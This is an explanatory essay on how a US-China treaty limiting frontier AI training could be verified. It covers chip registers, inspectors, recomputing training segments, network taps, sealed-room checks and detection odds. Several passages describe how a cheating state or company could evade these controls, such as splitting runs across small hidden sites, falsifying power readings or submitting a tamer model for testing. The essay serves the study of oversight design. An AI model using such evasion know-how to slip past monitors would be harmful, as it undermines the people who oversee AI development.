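To check the limit on size, inspectors would have to know how many chips a training run used and for how long. They would also need a way to confirm that the model a company sells is the one that was tested, since the company could submit a tamer version for testing. The claim about serving users is hard to check because most chips that run AI can also train it, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a 2024 survey by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart points out.

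*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, breaks claims of compliance down into four questions. Did the declared work happen as declared? Do the declared models and data have the properties the rules require? Did the known data centres do anything else? Does anyone have an undeclared data centre or a large, scattered collection of undeclared chips? The paper also warns that inspectors could correctly confirm that every run stayed below a limit while the models were still dangerous, because negotiators had set the limit in the wrong place.

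### Three approaches

Five days after the Shenzhen summit, twelve Chinese and Western authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) through the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The paper describes three complementary approaches to checking AI agreements, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. According to the paper, the techniques vary in maturity, and finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing.

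The main techniques fit fairly well under those three headings. Oversight relies on people who visit sites, read records and ask questions. Proof relies on calculations that should come out wrong if a declaration is false. Infrastructure means measuring devices and security features in the data centre.

| | Oversight | Proof | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Chip records, visits, interviews, tips | Coded records of a run, plus samples of its data and code | Readings from cables, power meters and chips |
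| What the checker sees | Buildings, chips, staff, some documents | Whether the samples match the declaration | Agreed measurements or an alarm |
| What stays secret | Whatever the host may withhold | Model weights, code and users' data | The content of the traffic |
| Maturity | Usable now | Parts work, but not yet for frontier training | Small prototypes |
| Where it fails | Hidden sites and loyal staff | Work that nobody declared | Tampering, and distrust of the device's maker |

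The approaches depend on one another. A calculation can show that a company's records are consistent, but only inspectors or devices can show that the records cover every chip in the building.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors need an inventory before they can check anything else. Scher and Thiergart's survey recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, since many data centres never train AI. A chip factory would report the serial number of each AI chip it made. The companies that package the chip, build it into a server and install it would each report receiving it, and inspectors would later compare these reports with the chips actually installed. They would learn how much computing power each country has without learning anything about anyone's models.

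Few companies would have to keep such records. Besides ASML and TSMC, the chain depends on three makers of high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could track nearly all new AI chips with existing methods and, as a last resort, could halt production at any factory they could not track. It leaves out legal and political obstacles, such as persuading China's chip factories to share their records.

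Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% of the total to particular facilities. The 15% is a minimum, because Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites. Intelligence agencies could probably locate many more chips. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

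Analysts can reliably use satellite images to find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the model before the H200. They look for cooling equipment, which distinguishes a data centre from an ordinary warehouse. The method may fail for smaller sites. Electricity records can help find these, but many factories use as much power, and smaller sites also have fewer employees and building permits that could reveal them. If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

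A chip could also help confirm its location. Servers in several known places send it a signal and time the reply. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server, because even light cannot go further and back in that time. The chip signs its reply with a secret key to show that it is the right chip. A well-equipped government could extract the key and use it to reply from somewhere else, so this method needs better protection against tampering than today's chips have.

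### Inspectors and insiders

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. Inspectors could count the chips, look for signs of tampering, review security and set up cameras. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes also placing inspectors alongside laboratory staff, whom they could question. It argues that an unapproved training run would then be about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller.

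The comparison is fair for a data centre that inspectors can enter, but not for an undeclared site. Inspectors also cannot tell by looking at a server whether it is training a model or answering users' questions. They would have to read its records, which are what companies most want to protect. Although inspection is the easiest method to start, this makes it one of the hardest for a host to accept.

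Staff know things that cameras would not show. Inspectors could interview engineers separately and look for inconsistencies, and a confidential channel would let employees report violations without waiting for an interview. If 200 people knew about a secret run and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 87%. With 20 people, it would be about 18%.

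Real employees would not decide independently whether to report a violation, because a cheating government would choose loyal people and threaten them all with the same punishment. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret training run could expect to be treated as a spy, and an American on a classified project might be treated little better. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

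### Repeating part of a training run

Most technical schemes for checking training are based on one that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit published in 2023. It would require a developer to keep a record of the training run that would be very hard to invent afterwards, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run.

Training is a long series of calculations, each of which slightly changes the model's weights. In Shavit's scheme, the chips save a hash of the weights from time to time. A hash is a short code computed from a much larger file, and nobody can work backwards from it to the file. Anyone who has the weights can recompute the hash, and it will no longer match if the developer has altered them. The developer keeps the weights themselves, the training data and the code.

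Inspectors later pick some of the saved points at random. For each one, they load the weights, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared data and code, and compare the result with the next fingerprint. A match is good evidence that this stretch of training happened as declared. The last part of the scheme is to monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody can do the forbidden work on chips that keep no record.

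Inspectors need to repeat very little of the recorded computation. If a fraction *f* of the stretches is false and inspectors check *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one false stretch is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 5% of the record false, 60 checks would find a false stretch about 95% of the time. If only one stretch in a thousand is false, the same 60 checks would find one about 6% of the time. The method therefore works much better for a rule against large secret runs, which would occupy the chips for a long time, than for a rule against brief experiments.

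An honest repeat of a calculation may not give exactly the same result, because thousands of chips add up numbers in slightly different orders and the rounding errors differ. A commenter on the LessWrong version of one recent design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, called exact repeatability a "re-engineering nightmare" and predicted that serious work would move to unmonitored chips. Someone replied that identical results are normal under fixed conditions. A system called Verde provides some evidence for this. By fixing the order of the arithmetic, it has produced identical results from language models on several kinds of Nvidia chip, but those models were answering questions, and a frontier training run is a much larger job.

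A developer might also supply data and code made to look like those of a permitted run. Baker and colleagues list tests to detect such material among the unsolved research problems.

To repeat a company's calculations, inspectors need material that includes its weights and code, which the company must keep secret. They could do this work in a sealed room inside the company's building and let out only the verdict. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing what went into it. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by the Tsinghua centre that Xiao helps to run, that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. That is right in principle, but the proofs are not yet practical for frontier models.

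### Devices on the cables and in the chips

A company could keep a perfect record of one run while using some of its chips for another. To rule this out, inspectors need independent measurements of what the chips did.

A network tap is a device on a data cable that registers all the traffic passing through it. To help verify an agreement, it would turn the traffic into hashes and send out only the hashes. Inspectors could later pick a hash and ask the company to produce the matching traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a gateway that would do this for a whole cluster. The gateway would supply the raw evidence that other checks need, but the paper explicitly does not address undeclared chips.

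Network taps are cheap where a data centre connects to the outside world, because relatively little data passes there. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya puts their initial cost at less than 0.01% of the data centre's. The connections between chips inside the data centre carry far more data, so inspectors would probably have to introduce taps there in stages.

An agreement could also cap the speed of connections between groups of chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, whereas a chip that serves users needs to exchange them with only a few others. The cap would therefore slow large training runs much more than ordinary use, and inspectors could check it without seeing any data. It would become less effective as developers got better at spreading a training run across sites with slow connections.

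Power meters are a cruder check. Training a model draws electricity in a different pattern from serving users, and inspectors could learn both patterns by running known tasks at the site. They could also use total electricity use to estimate how much work the chips did, then compare that with the work the company declared. A meter would not expose the company's secrets, but MIRI warns that indirect methods like this are hard to make reliable against someone trying to mislead inspectors.

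*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes two useful features already built into the chips. Platform attestation lets a chip give outsiders a signed statement that it is, for example, a genuine Nvidia product with the latest security updates. Confidential computing creates a sealed area within a chip and lets outsiders check which code is running there. That could prevent a company from showing inspectors a tamer model than the one it sells, because inspectors could confirm that the weights they tested were the ones later put on sale. However, cloud companies use these features to defend against ordinary criminals, and a government with months of physical access to a chip is a much more capable opponent.

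### One declared run

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10^26 operations, and a Chinese company wants to use 20,000 H200 chips for 80 days. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 5.5 × 10^25 operations, a little over half the limit. This example uses the techniques above roughly as their designers intend.

The company registers the site, the chips' serial numbers, the dates and the expected number of operations. It also submits a hash of its training code. American inspectors then know the size of the project but nothing about the method.

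Before training starts, a joint team visits. It checks the serial numbers against the manufacturer's records and finds 19,960 chips. The company produces repair papers for the other 40. The team then installs taps and power meters, seals the cabinets and inspects the cables.

During the run, the company saves the weights every five minutes and sends out a hash of them, which divides the training into 23,040 segments. After the run, inspectors choose 60 segments at random. The 1,000 chips set aside for checking then repeat those segments in a sealed room at the site, which takes about four days.

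Fifty-nine stretches match and one does not. The mismatch could mean cheating, a faulty chip or a clerical error, and a treaty that treated every mismatch as a violation would not last long. Under a procedure agreed beforehand, the company first gives more of its records to the machines in the sealed room. The records show that engineers replaced a server that day and wrote down the wrong software version. With the right version, the stretch matches. Inspectors interview two of the engineers separately, and their accounts agree.

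Inspectors then compare the company's declaration with the power readings. The company declared 5.5 × 10^25 operations for training and 0.2 × 10^25 for tests. The total estimated from the power readings is 5.7 × 10^25, give or take 10%. The declaration fits, but the margin of error could still hide about 6 × 10^24 operations of other work, more than a tenth of the declared run. Inspectors reduce that uncertainty by checking a sample of the hashes from the taps for traffic that belongs to undeclared work.

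The finished model is then put through the required safety tests in the sealed room, and its hash goes into the register so that inspectors can recognise it later. Identifying the model correctly does not make up for a poor test, and MIRI notes that AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them.

The report that reaches Washington may be only a page long. It confirms that the training run stayed below the cap, that the tested model came from that run and that inspectors resolved one discrepancy. It cannot rule out another run in an unregistered building.

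### Equipment that both sides can trust

If American engineers built the checking machines for the sealed room, the Chinese company would fear that the machines were stealing its model, while Washington would fear that machines built by Chinese engineers would always report a match. Both governments already have such suspicions. Beijing, for example, worries about remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips and a backdoor in Claude.

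Letting each side inspect the machines is not enough, because someone can alter a modern processor during manufacture in ways that even an electron microscope would almost certainly miss. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) reports that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival nuclear powers could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

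Cankaya, who works at MIRI, therefore recommends giving up on the jointly trusted chip. Instead, each government would bring its own computer to the sealed room. Both machines would receive the same data, repeat the same work and compare results, and nothing would leave the room unless the results matched. One rigged machine could block a result, which would start an investigation, but it could not release a false one.

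The two sides still have to trust the parts that connect the machines, so Cankaya keeps them simple enough to examine. The design copies signals with a splitter made of two fused strands of glass, which has no electronics and can be put under a microscope by either side. Other parts let light travel in only one direction, so inspectors can send a challenge into the room without anything leaking back along the same path. Every outgoing message goes to both governments at once, and the company can check that it contains only what the agreement allows.

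The design could fit around existing AI chips, use parts that are mostly on the market already, and be installed within weeks or months if suppliers were ready. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept it only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%. But it is a working draft, open to correction by experts, and it assumes guards, cameras and surprise inspections, which would have to be negotiated. The devices would also have to stop data from leaving the building by unmonitored routes. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that the materials for this would add less than 1% to the cost of the cluster.

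Developing verification devices jointly would help because each side is more likely to trust a device whose design it has tried to break. American and Chinese engineers could agree on a public design and build identical copies. Each government would then choose at random which copies to install and which to take apart in its own laboratory. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) finds that research on verification may be suitable for rivals to work on together, since it need not make anyone's AI more powerful. The paper cites as a precedent the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

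The two governments could propose such work in their existing AI dialogue. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends that the US government use that dialogue to prepare verification measures. Chip engineers from the two countries might need export licences before showing each other anything.

### How ready the techniques are

The main surveys reach more or less hopeful conclusions depending on whether they cover what is possible or what a government could install now. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere, finds that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology. Existing hardware could be enough to verify some of these agreements, while others would need heavy investment in new equipment.

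Baker and colleagues, who give the most detailed assessment, describe six largely independent layers of checking: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a state would have to evade all six to cheat. States could set up the three layers that rely on people fairly quickly, but they will probably be able to get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

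*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks 20 mechanisms by feasibility and finds that most of the feasible ones support monitoring or administrative enforcement. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are still in research and development, including meters that count operations on the chip and proof of what a training run did.

These assessments are broadly compatible. In December 2026 the two governments could exchange chip registers, admit inspectors and interview staff as soon as they agreed to, but they could not yet buy a device that could show, without exposing any secrets, what 20,000 chips had been used for.

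Engineers began to build parts of such a device this year. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test on two servers with 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute, during its ordinary work. The equipment is supposed to establish where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded.

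The most useful feature of Lucid's project is that the institute attacks the system using a plan the company cannot see in advance. The institute will publish the results even if the system fails. One target is to estimate computing work from power use to within 10%, the margin in the example above. Both companies are describing their own projects, though Lucid Computing acknowledges its system's limits, calling it "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has worked out how to go from two servers to 100,000 chips, or how to check that every tap is properly installed at that scale.

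Lucid also reports that, in Amodo's assessment, the mathematical methods for recomputing work have advanced significantly, but the security of the checking machines, the installation of taps and physical audits are all behind schedule. Independent attacks on recomputation systems had not started when Amodo made its assessment. Researchers who want to help can apply for free space in a single cabinet at a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, according to Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*.

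### Rules on running models

A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for months. A copy of the finished model can run on far fewer, and if the model is open-weight, users can run it wherever they like. Inspectors who could find every large training run might still miss most of the places where people run the models.

Rules on use also cover users' purposes, which hardware does not reveal. The same request for help with a software flaw could come from a hospital's security team or from a gang that wants to attack the hospital. Cankaya considers a permitted model doing a forbidden job the hardest violation to detect. The machines in the sealed room would have to analyze samples of users' conversations and assess their purpose. Cankaya expects a system to screen millions of tasks a day. At five million checks a day, even one technical error per million would give inspectors five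 false alarms to investigate daily.

Narrower claims about running models are much easier to check. Inspectors can repeat a single answer on a few chips, which takes far less work than repeating part of a frontier training run. In the LessWrong discussion, Cankaya suggested starting with these checks because the methods for checking training are not ready. A data centre might therefore be able to show fairly soon that it served only an approved model, though it could not show that nobody anywhere had misused that model.

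### Rules on algorithms

Limits on computing power get weaker as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. An agreement meant to last might therefore have to restrict research too. But a better training method can be a few lines of code or an idea in someone's head, and researchers could email it to another country.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, including whistleblowers, search warrants, ordinary intelligence work and reviews of companies' training code. Scher acknowledges that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. One risk is that a government able to search researchers' notebooks for forbidden ideas about AI could also search them for other ideas. Reviewers would also need to understand a company's best methods to judge whether they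 were legal, and could then use that knowledge elsewhere.

Experiments are easier to check than ideas, because researchers usually have to try a new method on many chips before they know whether it works. An agreement could limit the size of experiments rather than ban whole subjects. Inspectors could use the same registers, taps and meters as for training runs, though they would still be unable to check small experiments.

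## How much checking is enough, and how much states will accept

No inspection system catches every violation, so negotiators have to decide how reliable detection must be. The usual standard in arms control is that inspectors should be able to find a violation early enough for the other side to respond before the cheater benefits. Paul Nitze, an American negotiator, defended the INF Treaty on medium-range missiles to the Senate on this basis in 1988. For AI, this standard gets harder to meet each year, as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips. Meeting it may also require more access than either government will grant.

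### Finding a violation in time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, defines this standard numerically. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb and tries to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. It aims for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025).

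An AI agreement would need similar numbers. Suppose a forbidden training run takes 90 days, and a government needs 30 days to confirm the violation and stop it. Inspectors then have 60 days to find it. If they inspect once a month, and each inspection has a 40% chance of finding the run, they have a 64% chance of finding it in time. The same inspections would have a 99.8% chance of finding a run that lasted a year.

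The 62% detection rate in the earlier example follows from a standard rule. Parshall (2026) explains in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that a rational state cheats only if its chance of being caught is less than the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. If the gain were nine times the penalty, inspectors would need a 90% detection rate to deter cheating. They could not deter a government that expects AGI to bring permanent dominance, so they would have to find its training run in time to stop it.

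Good inspections at known sites cannot make up for a poor search elsewhere. Baker and colleagues point out that the overall chance of catching a violation is about the same as the chance in the weakest part of the system, because a cheater will choose that part. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in declared data centres but only 40% of those outside, a careful cheater would operate outside and face a 40% chance of being caught.

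Inspectors also have to avoid false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is cheating, and that inspections raise an alarm 90% of the time if it is and 10% if it isn't. After an alarm, the chance that the rival is cheating is only 32%. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 81%, but the second check uses up some of the 60 days. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) notes that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, since a state that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply.

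A clear finding of a violation is useless if nobody acts on it. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to avoid confronting violators to protect the negotiating process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The history of the INF Treaty gives this argument some support. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 but did not leave until 2019, a delay that an AI agreement could not survive.

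### The same capability with fewer chips

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 10^26 operations or more. A chip comparable to Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Completing a run at the limit in that time would therefore take roughly 32,000 chips.

Better algorithms reduce that number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Its central estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given point on the scale fell sixfold a year.

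| | At signing | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations for the same capability | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Chips for a 90-day run | 32,000 | 5,400 | 900 |
| Approximate power | 32 MW | 5.4 MW | 0.9 MW |
| Random chip checks for a 90% chance of finding the run | 1,400 | 8,700 | 52,000 |

The last row assumes that inspectors choose at random from the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips and always recognise forbidden work on a chip they check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) makes a similar calculation for a world with 2.5 billion chips and gets 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year. It estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year, so 52,000 checks in 90 days would be demanding but not absurd. Random checks would not, however, detect forbidden work on chips that are missing from the register.

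The sixfold figure is very uncertain. It rests on three families of Meta's Llama models, and the estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold. Even if the required computing power falls by only half each year, a 90-day run would take 8,000 chips after two years.

A cap of 10^26 operations may already be too high. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released that year each used less than that, and in many cases far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("In a rare move, Anthropic publishes its loss curves and reveals three generations of powerful internal models"). A treaty with that cap would have allowed Anthropic to train most of its 2026 models.

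A stricter cap would also restrict less over time. The proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At sixfold progress a year, the strictest limit would in less than four years allow models as capable as the most permissive limit allows now.

Negotiators could instead write a falling cap into the treaty. If they assumed threefold progress a year and got sixfold, the cap would be four times too high after two years. If they overestimated progress, they would forbid harmless commercial work and create pressure to abandon the schedule. A technical body could adjust the cap when progress sped up, but it might often be wrong. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of cases where there was none. Each cut to the cap would also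 bring smaller data centres under inspection. Scher and Thiergart likewise argue in their survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), that the amount of monitored computing power must either grow or be large from the start.

Another option is to limit what a model can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. A laboratory would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. Better algorithms would not loosen such a limit, because pretraining loss measures the result of training rather than the effort put into it.

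Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. A treaty would need further tests, and inspectors would have to run them during training, because a test at the end would detect a violation only after it had happened. Inspectors also could not test a model they didn't know about.

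Limits on research would slow the fall in the number of chips a run needs. Parshall uses another researcher's assumption that algorithms would improve by only 50% a year under a treaty like the one MIRI proposes, which also restricts research. At that rate, a 90-day run would still need about 14,000 chips after two years, enough for satellites to spot. But limits on research are among the hardest to check, and nobody has tested the 50% figure.

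Slower research would also change breakout time. Parshall calculates that at today's pace, a training run longer than about four and a half months isn't worth starting, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. At the slower rates, a run of up to two years would make sense. Inspectors would have more time to find such a run, but the cheater would need far fewer chips.

### The chance of finding a hidden project

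A 5,400-chip site would use less than 10 megawatts, the level above which satellite images can reliably detect data centres. In the study behind that figure, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that smaller sites are hard to identify because the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

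Those results are for data centres that nobody tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government disguises its sites, inspectors cannot rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the largest would be difficult to conceal. They give no probability for this judgement, but it means a determined state might hide the 32,000-chip run on the day the treaty was signed.

Parshall estimates the probability of catching a cheater who splits a training run among many small sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model and occasionally exchanges updates with the others. The smallest sites in the study have 16 chips and use as much electricity as about 20 American households. A cheater could hide one behind the electricity meter of a business that uses at least five times as much, and the United States has roughly 235,000 suitable businesses. A run of 10^26 operations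 over two years would need about 130 sites. About 2,650 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one site during those two years. By comparison, American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year.

Smaller runs are much harder to find. A run of 10^25 operations needs only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year, nine times as many as for a run of 10^26. If cheaters could also hide small sites inside much larger hosts, inspectors would need about 40,000 visits a year for the smaller run and 6,700 for the larger. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, 10^25 operations could achieve what 10^26 had achieved only about 15 months earlier. At the 50% a year that Parshall assumes, this would take nearly six years.

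These estimates apply to the American grid and assume that the meter readings are accurate, that no site has its own power supply, and that inspectors never miss AI chips at a site they visit. These conditions might roughly hold when a government polices its own companies. Parshall cites a similar case in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing electricity at sites that each used about as much as 16 AI chips. The utility compared readings from different points on the grid and cut the theft by more than 80%. But a government that was cheating could falsify the readings or use its own generators, so the estimates are of little help in finding a state-run project abroad.

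### What inspectors might reveal

Closer inspection usually requires more access, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. In their model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to check that it doesn't. Inspections must be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state would gain more from attacking, or from arming itself, than from keeping the deal. When no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states cannot agree, even though an agreement would leave both better off.

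If inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, the two states in the model could always make a deal, however quickly one of them could arm. With perfect inspections, the other state would see any violation at once and be no worse off than without a treaty. This suggests that the secrets surrounding AI are a bigger obstacle to an agreement than the speed of its development. However, the model assumes that everyone learns when a state has succeeded in arming, because the state would want to use its new strength in bargaining, whereas a government with a superintelligent system might prefer to keep it secret.

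Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's clearest cases. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for both hiding weapons and protecting him. Full access would have shown that the weapons were gone, but also how Saddam's guards worked, at a time when the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

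The most obvious secret in AI is the model itself. An inspector can examine a missile without acquiring it, but anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Holding inspections in a sealed room can protect the weights, but inspectors can still remember the training methods they see there. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem when it assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Those conclusions may satisfy readers who trust METR, but Beijing would be much less likely to accept an American assessor's verdict without the evidence.

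A second problem is that inspectors at AI companies might learn what the American military uses AI for, because the armed forces and intelligence agencies rent computers from some of the same companies that train commercial models. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to limit military competition in a technology without giving up its civilian benefits.

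A treaty could exempt military sites. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran required close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. That gap was tolerable because a bomb also needs nuclear material, which Iran produced at the monitored plants. An exempt data centre with a few thousand chips, however, could eventually carry out an entire forbidden training run.

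A register of data centres would also be a list of targets for sabotage or attack. Listing the largest sites would add little risk, since satellites can already see them. Governments have more to lose by listing small sites, which are also the ones inspectors most need help finding. As a compromise, each government could hand over an encrypted list and unlock only the entries that inspectors picked at random.

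Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between transparency and security to be worse for closed states than for states with a free press and privately owned facilities, because inspectors in a closed state may learn more that outsiders don't already know. By this reasoning, Beijing would find the same inspections harder to accept than Washington would.

### What earlier treaties achieved

States have often dealt with this problem by limiting only what they could check from outside. In early 1963, during talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and Moscow offered three (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). That summer they settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from abroad, and both continued to test underground. Naval treaties between the world wars limited battleships for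 a similar reason, since shipyards took years to build them in full view. A limit on only the largest data centres would follow the same approach, but it would cover less of the danger as algorithms improved.

The INF Treaty of 1987 needed inspectors because the missiles it banned were small and mobile. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. A later American proposal gave inspectors access to only one production site, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of any other. AI inspectors would need similar devices that reveal only one fact. But a single missile was proof of cheating under the INF Treaty, because the treaty banned the whole class, whereas an AI chip has many legal uses.

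A limit on computing power would resemble the START treaties of 1991 and 2010, which let each side keep an agreed number of long-range nuclear weapons. Under the 2010 treaty, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. Inspectors could count chips in much the same way, but not models, because anyone with the weights can make another copy. Years of successful inspections did not protect the 2010 treaty from a political crisis. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

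Nuclear safeguards are the closest match to chip monitoring, since they also track a scarce input through a mostly civilian industry. Their worst failure was in Iraq, which secretly tried to enrich uranium while the IAEA checked its declared sites. Inspectors discovered the program after the 1991 Gulf War, and many countries have since given the agency wider powers to look for undeclared activity. AI inspectors would have a harder job. The computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls sixfold a year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not. AI training also leaves no trace like the tiny particles from enrichment, which inspectors can collect on a cloth. Finally, the IAEA works mainly in countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI treaty would have to bind the two leading AI powers.

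The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, binds the leading powers, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants in both the United States and China. It also allows any member to demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, where the host may cover equipment unrelated to the complaint. These rules would suit data centres well. In the convention's first 25 years, however, no member demanded a challenge inspection, even though international investigators concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Governments may have been reluctant to make an accusation they might fail to prove. An AI treaty could make such visits less confrontational by giving each side a fixed number to use every year.

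The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped sponsor it and then greatly expanded its own secret programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people, whose deaths Moscow blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The earlier whistleblower example assumed that each employee independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation. If that had been true of the Soviet programme, someone would almost certainly have exposed it much sooner.

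In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch cheaters and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. If their argument was right, the agreement failed both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions. Research on AI algorithms, like biological research, is hard to check because a small team can do it in an ordinary building. Large training runs are easier to check, but this advantage will shrink if the number of chips they need keeps falling.

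### What Washington and Beijing have tried together

The United States and China have cooperated on verification before. After the United States lost its listening posts in Iran in the 1979 revolution, the two governments secretly set up stations in Xinjiang, in western China, to monitor Soviet missile tests. They had a common enemy, and neither had to open its own weapons programme to the other. Monitoring criminals or a third country's AI project would resemble this more closely than verifying limits on their own laboratories would.

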